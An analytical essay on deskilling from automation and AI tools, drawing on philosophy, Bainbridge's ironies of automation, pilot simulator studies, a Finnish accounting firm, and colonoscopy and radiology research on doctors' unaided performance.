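| | Ready-made meal | Compiler | AI-written contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the product | The manufacturer | The programmer, for the finished software | The lawyer |
| Who keeps the skill | Cooks and food technologists | Engineers who build compilers | Lawyers who still draft by hand |
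| Reliability and visible failure | Usually reliable; a bad taste is obvious, contamination is not | Very reliable; it rejects code that breaks the language's rules | Variable; a bad clause can go unnoticed for years |
| What the tool takes over | The whole job | Translation | Often the choice of terms as well as the wording |

Someone who buys a ready-made meal leaves all the cooking to the manufacturer, including the decision about what goes into the sauce. This does no harm, because the person eating it never needed to make that decision. Handing over the reasoning becomes a problem when the person is responsible for the result.

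For people who think the worry is exaggerated, the compiler is a better precedent for AI than cooking. Programmers are responsible for their software, though most could not write the processor's instructions by hand. Because a compiler follows the published rules of the programming language, a programmer who understands the code can explain what the program does, predict how it will behave and change it without looking at those instructions. A request to an AI system in ordinary English doesn't determine how the program will behave in the same way. The same request can produce programs that behave differently, so the programmer has to read the code to know what is in it. If AI systems turned precise specifications into programs as dependably as compilers translate code, much of this difference would disappear.

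The contract does badly on all four counts. Suppose a lawyer asks AI to draft a two-year agreement under which the furniture wholesaler buys 1,000 chairs a month at $40 each. The draft lets the supplier raise the price in line with a timber price index, with no upper limit. The clause is well written and looks ordinary. But the wholesaler has already promised to sell the chairs to shops at $48. A year later the index has risen by 30%, each chair costs $52, and the wholesaler is losing $4,000 a month.

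A lawyer who had chosen the terms herself would probably have asked whether her client could pass on a price rise. This lawyer used a tool to choose them, so nothing prompted her to ask, and the clause didn't look wrong until timber became expensive. She is still responsible for it. Her position would be more like that of someone buying a lasagne if an insurer covered mistakes in AI-written contracts and independent experts tested the tools. The comparison with cooking may become more accurate over time, but only if someone sets up an equivalent of food inspection for these tools.

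### Plato, Appiah and the skills worth protecting

Some writers think that certain losses would be bad even if the tool never failed and no one needed the lost skill. The oldest version of this complaint is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells of a king, Thamus, who rejects the invention of writing. Thamus predicts that learners will stop using their memories and, in the translation that The Baffler quotes, "will appear to be omniscient and will generally know nothing".

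The complaint about memory is a prediction of deskilling, while the one about appearances is a prediction that people will present knowledge they don't have. Thamus may have been right about memory, though defenders of new technology like to cite the passage as a false alarm. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes in The Atlantic that literacy "dulled feats of memory but created new powers of analysis", and Margondai and colleagues observe that few people now think literacy diminished human thought. As for appearances, readers have been repeating books they don't understand ever since. If AI writes a contract and nobody reads it closely, there may be nobody who understands it, whereas those books at least had an author who did.

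The passages of Appiah's essay in The Week's *'Deskilling'* include the view that "every advance has cost something" and a warning against sentimentality about obsolete abilities. In Appiah's account, calculators weakened mental arithmetic but allowed more people to do mathematics. Appiah is more worried about skills that people rarely need but must use immediately when they do. Someone who supervises AI is like a lifeguard who spends most days watching good swimmers in calm water and must act fast when one of them gets into trouble. Appiah also considers work whose main value is the training it gives. A term paper is tedious, but it teaches a student to build an argument step by step and weigh evidence, skills Appiah thinks conversation can't easily teach.

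A reader commenting on carlolc's post made a similar point, writing that a machine that can lift heavy weights doesn't remove the benefit of lifting them yourself. Carlolc had set aside such benefits, along with independence and the pleasure of being good at something, arguing that people who worry about deskilling are really worried about losing abilities they still need. That is true of many of them. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) traces the disagreement to why medicine is valuable. If it is valuable only because it makes people healthier, the loss of a doctor's skill matters less as the tools become more reliable. But if caring for a patient is also worth something in itself, that loss could still matter even when the tools are reliable.

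Philosophers who want to protect some skills therefore have to say which ones. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference paper, contrasts delegation that seems harmless, such as leaving the vacuuming to a robot or sums to a calculator, with delegation that seems wrong, such as letting a language model pick one's dates or write one's first academic essay. It explains the difference in terms of autonomy. It argues that people should keep the general capacities they need to make informed decisions over a lifetime and to govern themselves democratically, as well as those that AI can't simulate, such as moral thinking and decisions based on values.

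The paper gives four arguments for this. One appeals to the value of autonomy, another to the danger of unhealthy dependence, and a third to the right to an open future, which means that adults should not close off choices a child may want to make later. The fourth uses the case of an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can knock out electronics, presumably because people would then have to manage without AI. This case seems to support keeping a different set of skills than the other arguments do. After such a pulse, someone who can cook from scratch or fix an old engine would be far more useful than someone who can write an essay, yet cooking and repair are the standard examples of skills that people can safely lose.

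*AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) distinguishes skills from capacities. Skills such as basket-weaving and coding come and go, and losing them may be harmless because it frees time for learning others. Capacities are the abilities to know, create, form meaningful relationships and exert one's will, and Ferdman considers them part of what makes a human life go well. In an example the paper borrows, being at the top of Mount Everest is valuable because of the abilities a climber uses on the way up, and a person who arrives by helicopter gets the same view without the achievement.

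People practise thinking only through particular tasks. A programmer does it by working out why a program fails, and a lawyer by deciding what could go wrong with a deal. Ferdman's account of how people become skilled, through long practice on particular cases and learning from mistakes, suggests the same. Someone who hands over coding and takes up carpentry still has plenty to think about, but if they also hand over letters, holiday plans and arguments with the landlord, they may have few occasions left to use the capacity Ferdman wants to protect, even if losing each skill alone would be harmless. This is a good reason to doubt that a list of protected skills would work. It also supports Ferdman's other main claim, that the problem lies in people's surroundings and that it is unrealistic to expect each person to resist by willpower.

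The scholar Charles Ess would draw the line elsewhere. He counts knitting, driving a car and diagnosing an illness among the practices through which people develop virtues, and fears that people will lose such abilities or never have the chance to acquire them. On that view, the decline of home cooking was a loss from the beginning, and people have merely got used to it. Ferdman's view implies that it probably wasn't a loss, and that the decline of hand-drafted contracts isn't one either, as long as lawyers do something equally demanding with the time. The timber clause gives a law firm a stronger reason to keep its lawyers drafting, because a lawyer has to answer for the clause whichever view of drafting is right.

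## What earlier automation did to pilots and accountants

Airline pilots and accountants are responsible for work that machines do, and both used automation well before generative AI arrived. Researchers have put pilots in simulators with the automation switched off and interviewed accountants whose employer took away their software. Much of this research builds on a five-page paper about industrial plants.

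### Bainbridge's argument

In the early 1980s, engineers were automating industrial plants but keeping a human operator in the control room in case something went wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this plan undermines itself. Designers automate every task they know how to automate, leaving the operator mostly to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Operators used to learn how to take over by running the plant by hand all day. Once the plant runs itself, they no longer get that practice but must still handle emergencies.

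An experienced operator can bring a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets the output swinging around the target. Bainbridge thought that after years of watching automation run the plant, a formerly experienced operator might control it like a beginner, because the sense of how far and when to move a control fades especially quickly. People take over only when something is wrong, so the out-of-practice operator faces a job that needs more skill than usual. The operator also can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy handling.

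To find a fault, operators need to understand the plant and know what it is doing at the time. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. There is no time for this after an alarm, so even an operator with no loss of skill would start badly. Bainbridge also anticipated never-skilling, warning that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

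This argument applies only when a human has to take over, and Bainbridge noted that this isn't always necessary. If stopping the plant is simple and cheap, it can shut down automatically. If a fault does its damage within seconds, the response has to be automatic because no operator can react in time. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant. The argument is strongest when the process has to keep going and a person has a few minutes to act, as with an aircraft in flight.

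The argument also assumes that operators get no practice elsewhere. Bainbridge suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The most successful automation might need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely step in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. The argument predicts this, because operators get less practice as systems become more reliable.

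### Flying by hand

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested the effect of practice on 126 pilots from a European airline. Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud. The autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) had failed, so the pilots had to follow needles showing how far they had strayed from the radio beams that lead to the runway. The airline chose the pilots at random, which matters because good pilots are more likely to volunteer for such a test.

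Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, analysed the same flights again and described the four groups.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

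The long-haul pilots flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flight hours or years since flight school. Age probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the short-haul captains were about seven years older than the long-haul first officers but landed seven times as often.

The difference in aircraft is harder to rule out as an explanation. All the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320, and all the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is over four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but comparing the fleets can't fully separate differences between the pilots from the effect of the aircraft. Testing the same pilots before and after they changed fleets would be more convincing.

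The subtitle of the 2016 paper attributes the loss of skill to automation, which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. Long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are long. The A320 is also highly automated, and its pilots did better, so the results are stronger evidence that lack of practice harms manual flying than that automation does. They also suggest that a few landings a week do much to maintain that skill.

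*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared long-haul captains with short-haul first officers in a similar test. Seven of the 27 captains strayed beyond the limits for a licence check, against two of the 30 first officers. The samples in the two studies probably overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation. But every pilot in this smaller study had four simulator sessions a year, and that wasn't enough to keep about a quarter of the captains within the limits.

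*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that 30 airline pilots in the United States fell below the standard for an airline licence when they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the pilots had also overrated their own skills. Pilots who don't notice their own decline have little reason to ask for more practice.

### Losing track of the flight

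A pilot flying without automation has to steer the aircraft and also keep track of where it is, what comes next and whether the instruments are accurate. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested both kinds of skill in 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours.

The pilots steered fairly well. While arriving at the airport with neither autopilot nor flight director, they missed 7 of 48 speed targets and 5 of 48 altitude targets. With the autopilot on, they missed 4 and 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble during the busy few minutes when they broke off a landing and climbed away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, and in the other only 2. In the paper's text, the worse result is for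 flights with the flight director on, but in its table it is for flights without one. If the table is right, the conclusion that steering skills were "largely intact" is a little too favorable.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but only one pilot made no errors. Seven were at least two nautical miles off in judging where to break off the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three went below the minimum altitude. Four failed to make a descent that they had read off the chart and said aloud.

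In the last test, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments. They then made the pilot's altimeter read incorrectly, then the heading indicator, and finally every airspeed indicator in the cockpit. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Left the assigned path or neared a stall |
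|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five pilots who didn't check another altimeter left their assigned altitude. In the airspeed test, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such problems in training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

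These results don't directly measure a loss of skill, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who still navigated by beacon. Some of the tests were also so hard that a pilot from the 1970s might have struggled. When every airspeed reading was wrong, for example, the pilots had no accurate one to turn to. The evidence for a loss comes partly from the pilots' own statements: all 16 said they had once had considerable training with beacons, and none now practised with them. It also comes from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. Those pilots had kept most of their ability to scan instruments and steer, but were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

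One reason may be that steering comes with constant prompts. A needle drifts left, the pilot turns, and the needle shows at once whether the turn was right. The old navigation equipment doesn't prompt a pilot to check the chart and work out that the next turn is two miles ahead, so the pilot has to remember to do it. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. Pilots have also practised steering until it takes little thought, which makes the skill last. When a hand skill fades, the flight usually gets rougher, whereas a pilot who forgets a step in a procedure leaves it out altogether.

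Practice may also partly explain the difference in Casner's results. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two sometimes switched off the flight director as well. The pilots had therefore gone longer without practicing navigation than steering. Casner's study also used a looser standard for hand flying than Haslbeck and Hoermann's. It counted a deviation from the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while theirs measured how far pilots strayed. A pilot who had lost the fine control that Bainbridge expected to decline could do well on Casner's measure and badly on theirs.

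Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether watching the automation closely could keep navigation skills alive. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This fits the idea that pilots get some practice from following what the computer is doing. But an inattentive person would probably make more errors with or without years of automation, and a correlation among 16 people can't show which explanation is right.

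### The accountants who lost their software

Accountants have no manual skills to fall back on. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish firm of almost 1,000 people that kept other companies' accounts, including records of how their buildings and machines lost value. Keeping these records is harder than it sounds because the accounts and the tax return follow different rules. If a client buys a machine for €50,000 and writes off €5,000 in the first year's accounts but €12,500 for tax, someone has to record the €7,500 difference and carry it forward. They have to do this for every machine, every year.

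The firm had specialised software that did this and filled in the tax forms. In 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's technology, and the accountants had to do the calculations in spreadsheets. The 2018 paper says the firm had used the software for over a decade, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), which returned to the case with more interviews, gives seven years, from 2008.

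The accountants no longer knew how to calculate and report some of the write-offs, and they didn't know everything the software had been doing. Before the firm switched systems, they couldn't tell managers which features the new one needed. The firm dropped a feature that sounded like a luxury but recorded the differences between accounts and tax. Nobody recorded them by hand because nobody knew it had to be done. Months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't add up, and the firm had to pay the old software's makers to fix the problem.

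At least one of these accountants had not handled such assets before the software arrived, so hers was a case of never-skilling. The unit had also lost product understanding. When its head asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant answered that they came from the software's report.

The loss had stayed hidden because the software was so good. It was updated when the law changed and seldom made a mistake, so the tax office had little to complain about. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant copied them into her replies. The program could show how it made its calculations, but the accountants rarely checked. They also paid little attention in training sessions about new tax rules, since the software would apply the rules anyway. The one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date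 left soon after managers decided to drop the software.

To recover, the accountants studied the law and the old software's manual, and worked backwards from its stored records to find out how it had reached its figures. This solved some of the simpler cases. They wrote instructions for one another, and the firm, which had previously only encouraged outside training, made it compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The accounting manager hated losing the software but thought people now had a better sense of whether a number was plausible.

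The 2023 paper explains the loss as two vicious circles, which the simple model of practice and decay leaves out. In the first, relying on the software makes a tedious job easier, so people stop following the steps, keeping up with the rules and checking the results. Their skill falls, which makes the job harder to do by hand and the software more attractive. In the second, the firm gets more done with the same staff, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and skill falls further.

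The account is plausible, but the circles may not be needed to explain the forgetting. The software took over nearly all the difficult work as soon as it arrived, so ordinary disuse could explain most of it. Changes in tax law would explain some of the rest, because rules that the accountants never learned can look like rules they forgot. The circles better explain why nobody stepped in for seven years. The evidence is also thin, since Rinta-Kahila and colleagues had no test scores and only four of the people they interviewed had lost skills themselves.

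The case also does not show that the firm was wrong to automate. It had years of faster work with few errors, then a difficult period that better planning might have shortened. People had to take over because managers removed software that worked. If managers had kept it, the missing skill might have done no harm for many more years, although the firm would have depended entirely on its supplier.

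### How far these cases apply to AI

The accountants' experience is a limited guide to AI because their software was reliable. It followed fixed tax rules, so the figures an accountant sent off unread were usually correct. Someone who sends off a language model's work unread will sooner or later pass on a mistake. A lost skill can therefore do harm while the tool is still in use, not only after it is taken away. The mistakes might at least alert people to the problem earlier, if someone catches them, as the tax office did with the balance sheets.

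The software's fixed rules also made recovery easier. It treated similar assets the same way, so the accountants could work out part of the old method from its results, and its developers still understood the rest. A language model may handle two similar requests differently, so its past work is a poorer guide to how the job should be done. But a firm that loses one AI tool can usually buy another, or use it to teach staff what they have forgotten. Bainbridge's argument is weaker where a replacement tool can take over the work.

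Pilots also have to act at once when an airspeed reading is false, while most office work can wait until someone has looked up the rules. That makes a rusty skill less dangerous in an office, but the extra time is little help to people who, like the accountants, don't know that a step is missing.

Pilots also have to train and pass regular checks, which makes them a relatively favourable case, yet some still flew outside the limits or lost track of where they were. The accountants were not tested on whether they could do the work without their software until it disappeared. An office worker who uses AI to write reports is probably closer to the accountants.

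## Doctors who work without AI after getting used to it

Endoscopists, the doctors who inspect the gut with a camera, are easier to study than accountants because clinics already record how often they find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while checking the lining on a screen, mainly for adenomas. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 out of 100 patients has a rate of 28%, however many each patient has. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

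Detection software takes over part of the searching during the examination. It analyses the video and marks anything that looks like a growth, usually with a box and sometimes also with a sound. The doctor still has to steer the camera over the whole lining, because the software can mark only what the camera shows. The doctor also decides whether each marked spot is an adenoma or a harmless fold.

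*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites 44 randomised trials in which, overall, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI software and 36.7% without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work when they used AI. These gains were measured with the software on, so they don't show how well the same doctors do when it is off.

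### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software was automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done on its off days in roughly the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

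Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%, when working without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, about 60 in every 1,000 would leave with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

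The drop is a before-and-after difference, though some reviews wrongly call the study a randomised trial. The days with AI were chosen at random once the software was in place, but the 28.4% comes from the months before anyone had it. The study had no comparison group of clinics that never got the software, so nobody knows how much the Polish rate would have changed without AI. A study of US veterans' hospitals did have such a group, as Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, and the detection rate at its 97 hospitals without the devices fell by 0.7 points over the study period.

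### Other explanations for the fall

The detection rate may have dropped because the patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for these differences barely moved the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69, so age and sex probably don't explain the drop. But the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully adjust for differences in those reasons.

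The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose, from 795 before the software to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload could have left the doctors tired or short of time. But the extra patients may have filled appointments that would otherwise have gone to screening patients, leaving the doctors about as busy as before. Records of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera would show whether they were hurrying, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't have them, which Zhou considers an important gap.

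On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), compared with 22.4% on days without it and 28.4% before it was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without the software. Or the doctors may have become less watchful in general, and the software made up for part of this. The assisted rate fits either explanation, and its difference from the original 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment.

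Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these three figures that trials comparing AI with no AI may exaggerate its benefit, if unaided doctors do worse because they use AI on other patients. Someone who saw only the later months would think AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Wang and Baiocchi describe the same problem in trials that assign a tool afresh for every decision. Zhou replies that judging the argument requires checking, for each trial, whether the doctors in the unaided group had been using AI elsewhere.

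Detection rates fell most where they had been highest. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 percentage points. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good spell to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why the highest rates fell most, but it should also have raised the rates at centres that started low, and the rate fell at all four centres.

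Other measures of the same unaided colonoscopies changed less clearly. Advanced adenomas are those most likely to become cancer.

| Result without AI | Before the software | After its introduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.009 |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.92 |
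| Patients with cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

The number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, which agrees with the main result, although this drop isn't statistically significant. The figure for advanced adenomas stayed steady, which is more reassuring because it suggests that the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths. But doctors find so few advanced adenomas that this figure is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes a drop of almost half.

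Even if AI caused the whole fall, disuse probably doesn't explain it. The endoscopists still did 47% of the later colonoscopies without the software. In the simple model of practice and decay, someone who does half the work without AI eventually settles at a skill level of 0.83 instead of 0.91, even if skill fades at the faster rate. That is a loss of about 9%, whereas the detection rate fell by 21% in a few months. The comparison is rough because a detection rate is not a skill level, but Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill that quickly. He suggested that they might have changed their habits. Similarly, Budzyń and colleagues propose that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they make decisions without it, which would be a loss of effort more than of ability.

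### Skill reallocation

In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but dispute that it means AI is ruining doctors' abilities. They distinguish between automation bias and skill reallocation, either of which could explain the drop. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, as radiologists have done in experiments with deliberately false advice. It affects a single decision made with the tool present. Skill reallocation happens over months, as doctors practise one part of the job less and another part more.

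An endoscopist who expects the software to spot growths might put less effort into scanning every frame and more into exposing the lining behind folds, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. Her unaided detection rate could then fall while she got better at other parts of the examination. Van de Sande and colleagues think this does no harm unless hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the software is off or wrong. The researchers would protect those abilities partly through practice sessions without AI.

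The idea is plausible, but the letter goes too far in claiming that the Polish study shows doctors already reallocating their attention. To show that, researchers would have to find something the doctors had got better at, but nobody measured how much of the lining they exposed or how well they judged what they found. The nearest available figures didn't improve. Detection of advanced adenomas stayed level, and the number of examinations in which the doctor couldn't reach the end of the bowel rose from four to eight, too few to mean much. Even if attention did shift, a patient whose doctor missed an adenoma gains little unless the rest of the examination was better.

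Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal, offer the more worrying explanation that people wait for the software's marks instead of searching the lining systematically. They infer this from an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists moved their eyes a shorter distance over the image when detection software was on, and more often mistook normal tissue for a growth. They also worry about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and can also become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues had left these lesions out of the detection rate, and agreed in their reply that the effect might be larger with them included.

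The eye-tracking result comes from people using the software, so it doesn't show that they search less once it is off. Tracking the same doctors' eyes on days without AI would help, particularly if researchers also measured how much of the lining came into view. Seeing more of the lining than before would suggest that a doctor had moved her attention to the folds rather than got used to waiting for the software to draw a box.

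In a commentary published with the study, the endoscopist Omer Ahmad called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", as quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Budzyń and colleagues were more cautious in their reply to the letters, writing that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs trials to determine whether the effect is real.

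### Studies in Japan and Norway that found no decline

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had detection software in half its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with software to 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms. They grouped the endoscopists by whether each had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived.

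The researchers tracked the doctors over time by plotting a running total of how far their results were above or below an expected rate. A lasting change in performance would change the slope of the plotted total. In the rooms without software, endoscopists who had started with high rates improved, while those who had started with low rates showed no significant change.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists, who worked first without AI, then with it, then entirely without it again. Yuichi Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. Six endoscopists were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 mm or more, rather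 than patients with adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
| When doctors worked unaided | On days between AI days | In rooms without AI, while other rooms had it | After the end of AI use |
| Length of study | About 6 months | 3 years | About 3½ years |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
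| Unaided result after exposure to AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not fall | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish odds ratio, 0.69, lies outside that range, so the trial is fairly good evidence against a lasting loss of that size. The evidence about the inexperienced doctors is weaker, because they were still learning, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the final phase.

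Pedersen and colleagues explain the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results by timing. The Polish doctors worked unaided while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may wear off once doctors no longer expect the software's help. This can't explain the Japanese result, because those doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. The amount of unaided practice doesn't explain the difference between Poland and Japan either, because about half of both groups' colonoscopies were done without AI.

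The length of the Japanese study may matter more. A dip in the first few months could disappear in a three-year trend, and doctors can improve over three years for reasons unconnected with AI. Pedersen and colleagues make this criticism. Comparing the side-by-side rooms doesn't solve the problem, because doctors in both kinds of room were using the software. Testing for deskilling would require a group of doctors who never used it. The Polish study's short window avoids most of this slow improvement but makes its results more vulnerable to a sudden change in patients, which the suspension of screening may have caused.

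The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the software less. Experienced endoscopists did no better with it than without it, finding polyps in 26.7% of patients while it was on, and some disliked its sound signal. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool have little reason to change how they search, so removing it should affect them little. Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so any loss was probably among smaller growths. The Norwegian measure excluded growths below 5 mm, so it would not have detected a loss confined to those.

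*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong, because the study covered a single centre and included no doctors who had not used AI. The editorial also notes that the research team included developers of the software. It describes the decline in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although every doctor in that study was experienced.

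In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East raised a different concern about the Japanese results. Doctors working without the software found more invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%) and more high-grade adenomas, which have the most abnormal cells (4.6% against 3.0%). They suggest that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones, in which case skill reallocation would be moving attention in the wrong direction.

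*Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by Okumura and colleagues, gives the counts behind those percentages. Doctors found 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas without the software, and 16 and 72 with it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so these counts match the percentages only if the percentages are shares of all the growths found. The software helped doctors find many more small growths, which made serious ones a smaller share. Counted per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears, but doctors without the software still found about twice as many cancers.

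Okumura and colleagues think that the patients differed in ways the matching missed. The cancers averaged over 20 mm across, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook something that large because the AI has drawn a box around something else. Their explanation is the more convincing one, but imperfect matching is also a reason for caution about the study's other results.

### Radiologists who stopped using AI and recovered

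If the effect of AI on unaided work is temporary, it should fade after people stop using the tool. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally early cancers. The researchers took 980 chest scans that these radiologists had reported before they started using AI. Each radiologist reread their own scans without AI, first just after giving it up and again after three months without it.

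| Reading | Basis | Scans with at least one nodule reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before using AI | Original clinical report | 370 of 980 (37.8%) |
| Just after stopping | Study reading, images alone | 260 of 980 (26.5%) |
| After three months without AI | Study reading, images alone | 423 of 980 (43.2%) |

Because the scans were the same each time, differences between patients can't explain the changes, though they might in Poland. But nobody established which scans contained a nodule, so the rate includes any blood vessels that radiologists mistook for nodules, and it falls if they stop making that mistake. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less, and radiologists can reasonably disagree about whether something so small is worth reporting. The 26.5% could reflect missed nodules, stricter judgement or both. A separate panel of experts could have read the scans to provide a standard.

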